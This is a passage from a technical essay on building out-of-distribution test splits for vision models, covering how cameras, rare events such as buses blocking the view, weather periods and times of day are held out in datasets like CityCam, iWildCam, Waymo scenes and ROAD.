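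### Five street cameras out of ten

*Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* splits CityCam by camera and calls this split Camera-shift. Each round uses a new random draw of five training cameras and five held-out cameras. Each side has about 20,000 images on average, so the ten cameras together must account for roughly two thirds of the archive's annotated frames.

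Unlike the wildlife benchmarks, CityCam redraws its split each round. iWildCam2020-WILDS holds out the same 48 traps for everyone, which makes models easy to compare, but an unlucky draw remains in the benchmark. With CityCam, a camera over a very crowded junction may be OOD in one round and ID in the next. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten cameras. Running all of them would hold out each camera exactly 126 times, so differences in difficulty between cameras would largely cancel out of the average gap between ID and OOD performance.

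The published scores average only five runs. If each run has its own draw, a particular camera has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of being held out every time, and the same chance of never being held out. Across ten cameras, the expected number that are always or never held out is 10 × 2/32, or about 0.6, so five runs balance the cameras only roughly. A designer could improve the balance without extra computation by pairing the runs and swapping the two sides in the second run of each pair. Every camera would then be held out in exactly one run of each pair.

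The shift is clearly large, since the average NLL of an ordinary deep ensemble was 1.03 on the training cameras and 6.04 on the held-out ones. The description of the split doesn't name the ten cameras or explain why the researchers chose them. The draw is random within the ten, so the result applies to moving a counter between those cameras. It would extend to New York's other cameras only if the ten were typical of them.

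### Random or hand-picked cameras

Holding out cameras at random suits a designer who wants to know how a model will score at a new camera. The average score on the held-out cameras estimates this if they are a random sample of the cameras that a city might connect. When there are many cameras, random selection also tends to make the ID and OOD sides similar in difficulty. Koh and colleagues rely on this similarity when they compare iWildCam's ID and OOD scores directly.

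Choosing cameras by hand can help test methods for reducing the gap between cameras. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting*, Ciampi (2022) trained a vehicle counter on one subset of cameras from the same New York archive and tested it on another with different perspectives and surroundings. He selected the subsets to emphasize the shift, which was reasonable for testing such a method because a small gap would have left little to reduce. But a city can't use a gap that was deliberately made large to predict how a counter will perform on an ordinary new camera.

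His cameras were also held out less strictly than those in the other benchmarks, because the method, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains on annotated images from the first subset and unannotated images from the second. Training therefore includes the new backgrounds but not their vehicle counts. This matches a city that lets a new camera record for a week before using its counts, but not one that needs counts on the first day.

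Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which source is held out, as in a medical dataset in WILDS. Koh and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three hospitals, used a fourth for validation, and picked a fifth for the test because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Part of the gap between the validation and test hospitals arises because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the validation hospital was highest.

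Researchers can also select whole datasets. Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, because holding out locations caused no appreciable drop in object recognition. A dashboard camera passes thousands of backgrounds, which may make it hard for a model to rely on any one of them. The researchers therefore included the wildlife camera-trap dataset partly because its 16-point gap was large, and other archives may well have smaller gaps.

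### Few cameras or many

The number of training cameras affects what the test measures. A model trained on one camera cannot learn which parts of the image stay the same from place to place. When trained on hundreds, it sees each species against many backgrounds and each background with many species, so guessing the species from the background works less well.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* trained classifiers for cropped animals on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 locations and compared them at similar numbers of training images. Performance at unseen locations was stable once there were more than two training locations. With all ten locations, accuracy at unseen locations was 80.6% using a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% using half and 83.4% using all. Doubling the images from half to all gained only 0.4 points, so more photographs of the same ten places would probably not have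 solved the problem of generalizing to new locations.

More training locations may still help. The researchers used only ten because they wanted to study generalization from a few locations, and they expected the gap to narrow with far more. A city with hundreds of annotated cameras is closer to iWildCam2020-WILDS, which has 243 training traps, so the ten-location test is a poor guide to the results it can expect. Likewise, iWildCam2020-WILDS is a poor guide for a park ranger with photographs from four traps.

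Every camera held out for testing is lost for training, which matters most in a small archive. CityCam divides ten cameras evenly between training and testing, but a city with ten annotated cameras would train its real counter on all of them. A counter trained on five may do worse at a new camera than one trained on all ten. Holding out one camera at a time would leave nine for training, but it would take ten training runs, and each run would test only one camera, so only the average over all ten would mean much.

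### The same region or a new one

A held-out camera near the training cameras has a new background but the same climate, species and road markings, which would also change in another region. The Southwest benchmark avoids these additional changes by staying in one region. iWildCam2020-WILDS covers several countries but chooses its held-out traps at random from all of them, so a held-out trap will often have training traps from the same country. Neither benchmark tests a model in a region with no training cameras.

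*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) describes a public competition in which the training photographs came from 143 locations in the American Southwest and the test photographs from 100 locations in Idaho. Five of the eight classes in the Idaho images (moose, elk, wolf, black bear and pronghorn) do not occur in the Southwest images. The other three are deer, mountain lion and "empty".

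This means a model trained on the Southwest photographs alone would score zero on five of the eight classes. Its macro F1 over all eight could be at most 3/8, or 0.375, even if it labelled every deer, mountain lion and empty image correctly. Beery and colleagues therefore let competitors add computer-generated animals and photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife. Their own baseline, which used the iNaturalist photographs, reached a macro F1 of 0.125 and an accuracy of 27.6%. Both scores are very low, but the competition had no ID test to compare them with. It is also unclear how much of the error came from new cameras and how much came from animals that appeared in the training data only in volunteers' photographs, which are usually taken in better light and from closer up.

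Santamaria and colleagues held out cameras on a different continent. They added a small trainable layer to CLIP and trained it on photographs from the Serengeti in Africa. The model's accuracy was 84.8% on other Serengeti photographs and 16.2% on nine held-out locations in the American Southwest. CLIP without this training reached 34.7% at the American locations, so training on the African photographs made the model worse there. The two datasets also have different classes, 46 in the first and 16 in the second, so the 69-point drop doesn't measure the effect of new backgrounds alone.

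Road footage from different countries can share the same labels. The benchmark on ACCIDENT's *Out-of-distribution* page tests whether models can find when and where a collision happens in a video clip and name its type. It holds out all 1,573 clips from the United States for testing and leaves 454 clips from elsewhere for training, an unusually small training set for such a large test. The designers kept the split similar in size to the one for their in-distribution test so that a lower score would not simply reflect training on fewer clips.

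Matching the sizes rules out one alternative explanation, but the American clips may still be harder than the others, and a country's footage can also differ in its typical cameras, vehicles and road layouts. A third test set, made of clips from new cameras in countries that the training data already cover, would help separate the effect of the region from the effect of a new camera. A model that did well on this set but badly on the American clips would be struggling with the region, while one that did equally badly on both would be struggling with any new camera.

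## How are rare events held out?

To hold out a rare event, someone has to decide what counts as the event, find every recording that shows it, and keep all of them out of training. Holding out a camera doesn't require judging individual images, because each image comes with its camera's number, but no such number marks a rare event.

### Buses in front of five cameras

De Mathelin and colleagues call CityCam's bus split BigBus-Shift. They used the five cameras that have images marked "big-bus", which they describe as a large vehicle masking a significant part of the image. About 1,000 marked images form the OOD set, and the remaining 17,000 or so from the same cameras form the ID set. Both sets share backgrounds, camera heights and angles, so the OOD set tests the model on a new event in a familiar location.

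The marker's scope is less clear. Zhang and colleagues mention "big bus" only as a vehicle type and describe no tag for a blocked view. If the marker is only a vehicle type, a distant bus makes an image OOD, but a truck right in front of the camera does not. The two descriptions of the split also differ slightly. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* mentions only buses, while the later paper mentions any large vehicle. Anyone who rebuilds the split should look through the images on both sides before training.

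Large vehicles are a known problem for counters that add up a density map. Suppose a bus close to the camera covers 15,000 of the image's 84,480 pixels. For the bus to count as one vehicle, the network has to predict a density of 1/15,000 at each of those pixels. If it predicts 1/1,000 instead, which would be right for a car covering 1,000 pixels, the bus counts as 15 vehicles. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors occur only sporadically, so they barely affect the average error. A counter that is off by 15 on one frame in fifty and perfect on the rest has an average error of only 0.3 vehicles, which is a good reason to test these frames separately.

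The counter that de Mathelin and colleagues use doesn't sum a density map, so it avoids this error. It must still handle hidden cars and images unlike any in its training set. The average NLL of an ordinary deep ensemble was 0.89 on the ID images and 3.66 on the bus images. That gap of 2.77 is a little over half the gap for new cameras, so a blocked view at a familiar junction raised the NLL less than an unfamiliar junction did.

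### Ten frames of one bus

To hold out a rare event, the designer first defines it in a way that another person could apply. "A bus is in the picture" and "one vehicle covers at least 40% of the picture" select very different frames. The designer then needs a way to find the event, such as human tags, an object detector or a score, and a threshold if the result is a number. Next, the designer removes the whole episode containing the event from the training data and searches the remaining training data for cases that nobody tagged. Both of these steps are easy to skip.

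Suppose a bus takes ten frames to pass a CityCam camera, at about one frame per second. The numbers are invented.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View covered (%) | 4 | 11 | 22 | 35 | 46 | 52 | 44 | 33 | 17 | 5 |

With a threshold of 40%, the annotator tags frames 5, 6 and 7. If the designer holds out only those three, frames 4 and 8 stay on the ID side. If a random 90% of the ID frames then go into training, at least one of these two is almost certainly among them. The model then trains on a frame of the same bus in the same street, recorded a second before or after a test frame. A random split causes the same kind of leakage, but here it makes the OOD score too good.

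The missing tags also lower the ID score. A few of the seven untagged frames will end up in the ID test, and counting is harder in them than in ordinary traffic. If the model reports high uncertainty on frame 4, this counts as a false alarm, even though a third of the view is missing. Each of these errors makes the difference between ID and OOD look smaller than it is.

De Mathelin and colleagues describe splitting by the marker alone. If every crossing looked like the one in the table, holding out the 1,000 marked images would leave about 2,300 partly blocked ones among the 17,000 ID images, or 14%. The real number depends on how readily the annotators used the marker. If they marked every frame with a big bus in it, hardly any partly blocked images would remain in the ID set.

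The designer can fix this by taking all ten frames out of the ID set, testing on the three tagged frames, and either dropping the other seven or reporting them separately as a milder case. Finding the frames is fairly easy in CityCam because Zhang and colleagues' annotators matched vehicles from frame to frame. Once a bus has a tag in one frame, a short program can find every other frame that shows it.

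The boxes also help with the final search. The designer can sort the training frames by how much of the image the largest box covers and look at the top few hundred. This would turn up trucks, missed buses and perhaps a van parked right under the camera. If an archive has no boxes, the designer could instead use a network's numerical summaries of the images to find training frames that closely resemble the tagged ones.

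### Scoring scenes for rarity

People can tag buses in 18,000 images, but driving archives are far larger, so designers usually have a program screen them first. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses an automatic evaluator that rates clips from 1 to 10. Normal driving gets 1 or 2, hard braking or a hidden hazard gets 7 or 8, and an imminent collision gets 9 or 10. The evaluator rated more than 100,000 30-second clips, and experts then reviewed the ones that passed the screening. They accepted 81.72% as significant rare events. To estimate how many rare clips the evaluator missed, the experts would also have to review a sample of the clips it screened out.

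A score can also measure rarity directly. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), the researchers had a language model extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions, and gave every element a score called inverse document frequency. In its usual form, for an element that occurs in n of N scenes, this is

IDF = log(N / n)

Rarer elements score higher. An element found in half of all scenes scores 0.7, and one found in 10 of 100,000 scenes scores 9.2. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000.

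The two scores would select different scenes. A carnival float parked beside the road is very rare but doesn't require the driver to react, so it would score high on the second and low on the first. A car that brakes sharply in a queue would do the opposite. Either choice is valid, but a model's result on "rare scenes" depends on which one the designer made.

### One archive, three kinds of unusual

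Navarro and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters by holding out three different parts of the same 45,000 Waymo scenes. They compare each split with a uniform one, where the unseen scenes are chosen at random. All four splits use 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for validation (the "seen" score) and 15% for the unseen test.

The models have to predict where a road user will go, and each offers six possible paths. The main error measure, MinFDE6 (minimum final displacement error), looks only at where the paths end:

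MinFDE6 = min over k = 1, …, 6 of ‖ predicted endpoint k − true endpoint ‖

MinFDE6 counts only the closest of the six predicted endpoints, so if they are 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 metres from the true one, MinFDE6 is 2 metres.

The table gives averages over five models. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

| Split | MinFDE6, seen (m) | MinFDE6, unseen (m) | Average rise | Collision rate, seen | Collision rate, unseen |
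|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.60 | 4.63 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| BackgroundAgents | 4.82 | 5.69 | 21.1% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| EgoSafeShift | 4.57 | 4.93 | 10.9% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Environments | 4.08 | 4.42 | 13.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The average-rise column gives the mean of the five models' percentage rises. If the rise for BackgroundAgents were calculated from the mean errors instead, it would be 18%. The two methods give different results because one deliberately simple model, which sees only the car's own past path, has errors more than twice as large as any other model's. It therefore has the most influence on the mean error, and its errors rise by only 12%.

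BackgroundAgents holds out the scenes with the most road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's decisions. The researchers mask out these road users before the test, because a good model should make the same prediction without them. The 21.1% increase in error therefore reflects both the busier scenes and the masking. Masking can't affect the simple model, which doesn't take other road users as input, yet its error rose too. So at least part of the increase probably comes from the kind of scene. Masking may also explain the lower collision rate.

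EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest safety scores, which are the most dangerous ones. In these scenes, several road users are typically about to cross the car's path. An earlier benchmark, SafeShift, scored the danger in a scene as a whole, while Navarro and colleagues score it from the car's point of view. Of the three shifts, this one raises MinFDE6 the least but is the only one that clearly raises collisions, so it would look like the mildest shift if only MinFDE6 were reported.

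The held-out scenes in Environments are mostly simple ones, with long, straight roads and few crossings. The researchers grouped the road layouts into ten clusters and held out the most clearly separated ones, as measured by silhouette score, which compares a scene's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The simple model's error fell by 4.6% on the held-out scenes, but the error of AutoBot, the smallest of the four full models, rose by 36.6%, evidently because training on complicated junctions had not prepared it for fast, straight roads.

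Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the difference between the 10.9% and 13.0% rises could easily be due to chance. The rises themselves seem too large to be chance, since no model's MinFDE6 changed by more than 1.3% on the uniform split.

The three test sets barely overlap. Navarro and colleagues measure overlap as the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random draws of 15% would overlap by about 8%, as the uniform test set does with each of the others. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by only 1%, so roughly 2% of the scenes with the most irrelevant road users are also among the most dangerous, compared with 15% expected by chance. Nearly every scene that one benchmark holds out as unusual is available for training or validation in the other.

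### Recording rare scenes on purpose

An archive contains only the events its cameras happened to capture, but researchers can also go out and record rare events themselves. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) present 1,000 driving scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They tested existing models on these scenarios without training them on any. The best, Alpamayo 2, planned paths on average 2.5 metres from the reference path, compared with 10.9 metres for UniAD, an older model that doesn't reason in words.

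These results rank the models but don't give an ID-OOD gap, because the collection consists of unusual scenarios with no matching set of ordinary ones. The cars, cameras and roads were presumably also new to most of the models. BigBus-Shift already includes a matching set, since its ordinary frames come from the same cameras as its blocked ones.

Researchers can also stage rare events. For *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution* (2022), Maag, Chan and colleagues placed 13 types of object, including bags, umbrellas and toys, on streets and filmed them from an approaching vehicle, starting 20 metres away. They knew the distance to each object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) does something similar for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and found that models often classified the objects as normal parts of the scene with high confidence.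 Staging lets the designer control what appears and when, but it limits the test to objects that someone thought of and could safely put on a road.

Extracting truly rare events requires a huge archive. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving. Rules and a multimodal language model reduced these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about one mile for every 3,100 searched. Recording more is an inefficient way to find rare scenes because each further hour on the road brings mostly common ones, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out.

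Xu and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, NAVSIM, for filtering an existing dataset, which may miss much of the variety of rare events. Their own scenes also come from filtered driving logs, but from a far larger collection, so their objection is really to small archives. The objection doesn't apply to BigBus-Shift, but only because a bus in front of a New York camera is not very rare.

The Waymo benchmark doesn't hold out rare events either. Of its 4,021 segments, 2,037 are for training, so a model can train on rare scenes before it is tested. A designer could make a stricter test by holding out one of the benchmark's 11 categories, such as construction zones. Each segment lasts 20 seconds, which is long enough to keep most episodes whole. But each segment has only one category, and *Dash2Sim* notes that rare features often occur together. A segment showing a cyclist in a construction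 zone might be filed under cyclists and so stay in the training set. The designer would have to search the other ten categories for construction zones, just as with untagged buses.

### How rare is rare enough?

EgoSafeShift treats about one scene in seven as unusual and BigBus-Shift about one image in 18, while the Waymo search kept about one mile in 3,100. A stricter threshold selects events closer to what people mean by rare, but soon leaves too few examples. If Navarro and colleagues had kept as small a share as the Waymo search, their 45,000 scenes would have yielded a test set of about 14.

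A dataset can have many frames but few events. Maag and colleagues labeled 1,129 frames from only 20 sequences, so a model that fails to recognize one umbrella may fail on some fifty frames in a row. Similarly, 1,000 bus images would show about 330 crossings if annotators tagged three frames of every bus, but might show fewer than 20 if buses often stood in front of the camera for a minute. A benchmark should report the number of events as well as the number of frames.

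Scenes just above any threshold resemble those just below it. With a threshold at the 85th percentile of the safety score, a scene at the 84th percentile is available for training and one at the 86th is OOD. Leaving out a band of scenes around the threshold would make the two sides more distinct but leave less data. The error can also be reported separately for the 85th to 90th percentile, the 90th to 95th, and the top 5%. If it rises steadily from band to band, that suggests the score measures something that affects the model's performance, and the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

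A percentile cutoff also depends on the archive. The most dangerous 15% of scenes from a quiet suburb might look ordinary in a city centre. A fixed rule, such as 40% of the view covered, applies the same standard to every archive, but the designer can't know in advance how many frames it will select.

### What is the right count behind a bus?

A blocked view also affects the label the model is scored against. Suppose 12 vehicles are on the road, and one of them, a bus, hides five others. An annotator who boxes only the visible vehicles records 7. If the model predicts 7 with a standard deviation of 2, its NLL (lower is better) is 0.69 with the annotator's count and 3.82 with the true count.

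De Mathelin and colleagues warn of unreliable annotations only for the rain images, but the bus images seem to have the same problem. The NLL gap of 2.77 could therefore be too large or too small. For example, if an annotator counted only the visible vehicles, a model that has learned to do the same is scored as correct even though it missed five hidden vehicles.

The frames before and after the bus can sometimes show how many cars it hides. If the traffic is standing at a red light, the cars that were there before the bus arrived are probably still there behind it. This doesn't work with moving traffic, because at one frame per second a car can pass entirely behind the bus. A simpler solution is to restrict the task and its scoring to the visible part of the road, much as Maag and colleagues ignore everything outside the road surface. The designer can also use the bus frames only to test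 detection, which needs no count. An ordinary deep ensemble did moderately well at that, with an AUROC of 77.9%.

Driving benchmarks have a related problem, because in an emergency the path the recorded driver took is only one of several reasonable ones. For example, a car might be right to leave the road to avoid a falling scooter. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments, and they score a model by how closely its path matches the ones the experts preferred. MinFDE6 compares a model only with the recorded path, so in EgoSafeShift's dangerous scenes, a model that brakes early and safely still gets a large error if the recorded driver kept going.

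## How are weather periods and times of day held out?

Designers hold out a weather period either by cutting the recording at a chosen time or by selecting frames using weather labels. Cutting by time is simple and keeps neighbouring frames together, but the weather may not change at that moment. Selecting by label follows the actual weather, as long as the labels are correct. Rain is easier to find in an archive than a bus briefly blocking the view, because it can last all afternoon and affects every frame until it stops. Its start and end are less clear, though, because it may begin as drizzle and the road stays wet after the sky clears.

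### One rainy afternoon in New York

CityCam's weather split, Weather-Shift, uses images from three cameras (numbers 164, 166 and 572) on a single day, 23 February. Images from before 2 pm are ID and later ones are OOD, with about 2,500 in each set. The main text of *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* describes the OOD images as blurry from water drops on the camera. But according to its appendix, the rain started only around 4 pm, and the drops mainly affected camera 164. The OOD set must therefore also include images taken before the rain and rainy images taken through fairly clear lenses.

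If the afternoon images are spread evenly between 2 pm and 6 pm and the three cameras contribute equally, half of the OOD images show no rain, and only about a sixth come from camera 164 after the rain began.

This matters for the scores. An ordinary deep ensemble had an average NLL of 1.25 on the ID images and 2.25 on the OOD images. The gap of 1.00 is much smaller than the 5.01 for new cameras or the 2.77 for buses, so rain looks like the mildest of the three shifts. But the dry images pull the OOD average down. If a share r of the OOD images is affected by rain and the rest are as easy as the ID images, then

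L_OOD = (1 − r) · L_ID + r · L_rain

where each L is an average NLL. The gap on the affected images alone is

L_rain − L_ID = (L_OOD − L_ID) / r

With r = 1/2, this gap is 2.00. With r = 1/6, it is 6.00, which is larger than the gap for new cameras. The real value probably lies in between, because rain also changes the pictures from the two cameras with clearer lenses. Separate scores for each camera and hour would narrow it down.

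The dry images also make it harder to tell methods apart. Across six kinds of ensemble, the OOD NLL ranged only from 2.22 to 2.33, about as much as repeated runs of one method vary. On new cameras it ranged from 3.64 to 6.24. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* introduces DARE, which trains networks with large weights so that they disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. DARE had the lowest OOD NLL of the six on new cameras and buses but the highest on the rainy afternoon.

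DARE had the lowest calibration error on the same images, 0.07 compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others, although it ranked last on the other score. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often the true count falls within its predicted range. Neither ranking is very secure, since DARE's calibration error had a standard deviation of 0.04 over five runs.

### Why cut at 2 pm if the rain starts at 4?

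The description of Weather-Shift doesn't explain why the images are split at 2 pm, but one sensible reason is that this divides them into equal halves. The split may also fall in a pause between recordings, because Zhang and colleagues recorded four separate hours a day. If two of those hours were before 2 pm and two after, no training frame would have a near-copy in the OOD data.

An early cut also keeps rain out of the training set. Rain may not reach every camera at the same minute, and the counter would learn something about rain from a few drizzly frames in training. Dry frames in the OOD set and rainy frames in the training set both make the gap look smaller, but the dry frames are easier to deal with because a designer can remove them later and recalculate the score in minutes. Removing rainy frames from the training set requires retraining the model.

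Cutting at 4 pm instead would make the OOD set almost entirely rainy. If the images are evenly spread, as assumed above, the OOD set would shrink to about 1,250 images and the ID set would grow to about 3,750. The ID set would also cover more of the afternoon, so the two sets would differ less in traffic and light. But the result would depend on exactly when the rain began. If the cameras were recording at 4 pm, the last ID frame and the first OOD frame would be only about a second apart.

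Leaving a band between the two sides avoids these problems. The designer could train on images from before 2 pm, leave out everything until 4:30 pm and test on the rest, which gives the rain half an hour to set in. This would leave about 940 OOD images out of 2,500. The dry images from between 2 pm and 4 pm can form a separate test set, and if the counter already does badly on them, rain can't be the reason.

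### Selecting images by weather label

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, test a monitor for object detectors that warns when image quality is too poor. For real weather, they use three collections of driving recordings: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. Images labelled with ordinary weather form the ID sets, and those labelled with severe weather form the OOD sets. The severe weather is heavy snow, dense fog and heavy rain in Seeing Through Fog and DSERT-RoLL, but only heavy rain in BDD100K.

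Results are easier to interpret when each kind of weather has its own set. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, while snow adds small bright spots as it falls and covers lane markings. With a single "bad weather" set, the score would depend on how much fog and snow the archive happened to contain.

A weather label describes the conditions during a drive, which may not be visible in every image. Becker and colleagues therefore removed by hand the images in which the road was wet but no rain was visible. They also left out DSERT-RoLL's light weather, such as light rain, and tested it separately, because it is hard to say whether such images belong with ordinary or bad weather. Leaving out light weather, like leaving out the hours between 2 pm and 4:30 pm in the CityCam example, makes the test easier than real use, where drizzle is common.

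Whether to remove images of wet roads depends on the task. The monitor is meant to react to poor image quality, and an image of a wet road under a dry sky can be perfectly sharp. A vehicle counter might still make errors on that image, because wet roads reflect headlights and cars. The description of Weather-Shift lists "reverberation", apparently meaning reflections, as one way that rain damages the images. Applying the same filter to CityCam would therefore remove some of the images that a counter most needs to be tested on.

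Manual filtering also makes a split harder to reproduce. Two people may disagree about whether faint streaks count as visible rain, so the designer should write down the rule and publish the list of remaining images. The ID images should get the same check, because a forgotten label can leave a rainy image among the clear ones. Becker and colleagues don't report how many images are in their weather splits, so it is unclear how much the filtering removed. As with rare events, the number of separate drives would be just as useful.

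The term "in-distribution" also means something different here than in CityCam. The monitor was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so both the clear and the foggy driving images come from archives that were absent from its training. The clear images are ID only in the sense that the weather is normal. Snow and rain are not entirely absent from the training data, since COCO includes photographs of skiers and of people with umbrellas. This setup is acceptable for a monitor that should recognize a degraded image from any source. To measure how much fog reduces a detector's performance, however, a designer would have to train the detector on clear images from one of the driving archives, then test it on other clear images and on foggy ones from the same archive.

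In half of their weather tests, Becker and colleagues added artificial snow, fog or rain to the training images, which made real bad weather easier to detect in every case (for heavy rain in BDD100K, the AUROC rose from 65.0% to 88.5%). The photographs of real bad weather were still held out, but the monitor had trained on imitations of it. Such training isn't possible for a condition nobody thought to imitate, so only the tests without artificial weather measure how well a monitor detects unanticipated conditions.

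A designer could also split CityCam by label, because its annotators gave each frame one of five weather tags. The rainy frames from all cameras over the four weeks would probably cover more than one rainy day. Some of them would presumably be merely wet or dark, so the formula for a diluted OOD set applies here too. If 30% of the tagged frames looked like ordinary traffic, a measured gap of 1.00 would correspond to a gap of 1.43 on the other 70%.

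### Whole videos from day and night

A designer can also assign whole videos to one side of the split according to the conditions in which they were recorded. *ROAD* (Singh, Akrigg and colleagues, 2021) does this with 22 videos recorded from a car in Oxford. Most of the videos last 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and together they have 122,000 labelled frames. Annotators drew a box around every active road user, leaving out parked cars, and labelled its type, its action and its location relative to the recording car.

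The common test set has four videos, one each for sunny, overcast, snowy and night-time conditions. The researchers split the other 18 videos in three ways, each with 15 for training and three for validation. In the table, "agents" is the task of finding each road user and naming its type. "Events" is harder because the type, action and location must all be correct. The scores are mAP, and a predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

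| Split | Validation videos | Training videos in the same conditions | Agents, validation | Agents, common test | Events, validation | Events, common test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 overcast | 4 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 3 night | 0 | 17.2 | 40.9 | 6.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 3 sunny | 4 | 35.3 | 42.6 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

Only split 2 holds out a condition. Splits 1 and 3 test the network on new videos in familiar conditions, so they work like ID tests in which no test frame has a neighbour in training. The night scores are less than half of the overcast ones and roughly half of the sunny ones. The number of labelled boxes doesn't explain this, since the night videos have about 79,000, compared with 60,000 in the overcast videos and 84,000 in the sunny ones. Recognizing what the recording car is doing, such as stopping or turning left, was also hardest at night, with a score of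 33.5, compared with 57.9 in overcast videos and 43.7 in sunny ones.

Singh and colleagues point out that the network trained without night videos does about as well as the other two on the common test set. It came second for both agents and events, which is more puzzling than they suggest. A quarter of the test videos were recorded at night, so one would expect this network to score lowest. Singh and colleagues attribute the good results on overcast videos to the absence of both darkness and glare.

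The split 2 network may have made up for its weakness at night by doing better in daylight, because its training set had three more daytime videos than the others. Alternatively, three night videos may be too few to teach a network much about driving at night, in which case all three networks would do badly on the night test video. The low validation score in split 2 would then have more to do with the difficulty of night videos than with holding them out. A separate score for each test video would help decide between these explanations, but the published test scores cover all four videos together.

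Keeping videos whole means nobody has to choose a cut time within a recording, but it leaves few videos to divide among the splits. ROAD has only four night videos, and the researchers made no snow split because only one of the 18 videos shows snow. Each video also gets only one of four condition labels. The collection includes rainy drives, but rain is not one of the four, so those videos must have another label. Anyone who wanted to hold out rain would have to watch the videos and relabel them.

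### What counts as night?

A person can pick out the night videos in a collection of 22, but a year of street-camera footage needs a rule for separating day from night. A fixed hour works poorly because 5:30 pm in New York is dark in December and bright in June. On 23 February the sun sets there at about 5:40 pm, so even Weather-Shift's rainy afternoon may end in dusk.

The height of the sun is a better characterization function. A short program can calculate it from the date, time and camera position, without anyone looking at the images. The splitting function could then label a frame as day if the sun is above the horizon and as night if it is more than 6 degrees below, the usual definition of the end of civil twilight. Frames in between can be left out or scored separately.

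Images can also be split by average brightness instead of time of day, but the two don't always match. A bright shop window or a well-lit junction could put a night image on the day side, and a thunderstorm could put a day image on the night side. A brightness split would be useful for studying how well a counter works on dark images, but not for deciding whether a city can leave it running overnight.

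### Months and seasons

Weather-Shift covers one day, and all of CityCam covers four weeks. Neither is long enough to show whether a counter that works in February may still fail in August. Long-term Thermal Drift is a longer dataset, with eight months of recordings from one thermal camera, which records heat instead of light. In winter a person is much warmer than the ground and stands out, while on a hot day the pavement can be about as warm as skin. A detector trained in winter could therefore get worse towards summer even if the camera never moves.

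To test this, a designer can train on one month and hold out the other months. Alternating days within the training month can serve as the ID test, as in the wildlife benchmark from the American Southwest. The designer can then compare the error in each later month with records of temperature, humidity and hours of daylight.

Such a comparison can easily mislead, because from winter to summer the temperature rises along with the time since training. A steady increase in error could come from warmer weather, an ageing sensor or changes to the street. If the error drops on an unusually cold day in May, temperature is the better explanation. A second winter would help even more, because an error caused by the season should then return to its earlier level, unlike one caused by ageing, but eight months of recordings are too short to include one.

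### Testing at growing distances

Most splits compare one in-distribution set with one out-of-distribution set, which gives a single performance gap. In a graded split, the designer divides the held-out data into steps progressively further from the training data and scores each step separately. Suppose two vehicle-counting models were trained on images from the same month. The table shows invented average errors for both models, in vehicles per image, for each of the next four months.

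| Counter | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.25 |

A two-sided split would rate the counters as equal. The monthly errors show that the city could rely on counter B for three months before having to retrain it, while counter A gets a little worse each month. They also allow a stricter test of the uncertainty estimates. Counter A's standard deviation should rise with its error. If it stays at its initial level, the counter becomes more overconfident every month, and the monthly steps show when this starts to matter.

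The Weather-Shift images already contain such steps. Sorting them by time and camera gives the following sets. The sizes are again estimates, calculated as if the images were evenly spread.

| Step | Images | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Dry morning (ID) | All three cameras, before 2 pm | 2,500 |
| Dry afternoon | All three cameras, 2 pm to 4 pm | 1,250 |
| Rain | Cameras 166 and 572, after 4 pm | 830 |
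| Rain and drops on the lens | Camera 164, after 4 pm | 420 |

The last step comes from a single camera, so its score should be compared with that camera's own morning images. Otherwise, a low score caused by a difficult junction could be blamed on the drops. The more severe steps also contain fewer images, which is hard to avoid because severe conditions are usually rarer.

A graded split assumes that each step is further from the training data than the one before. With artificial damage, the designer can set the level, but a higher level doesn't always have a greater effect on a model. Becker and colleagues applied 19 kinds of damage to photographs at five levels of severity. Their monitor turns each image into a list of numbers z and compares it with the average μ for clean images:

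S = 1 − z · μ

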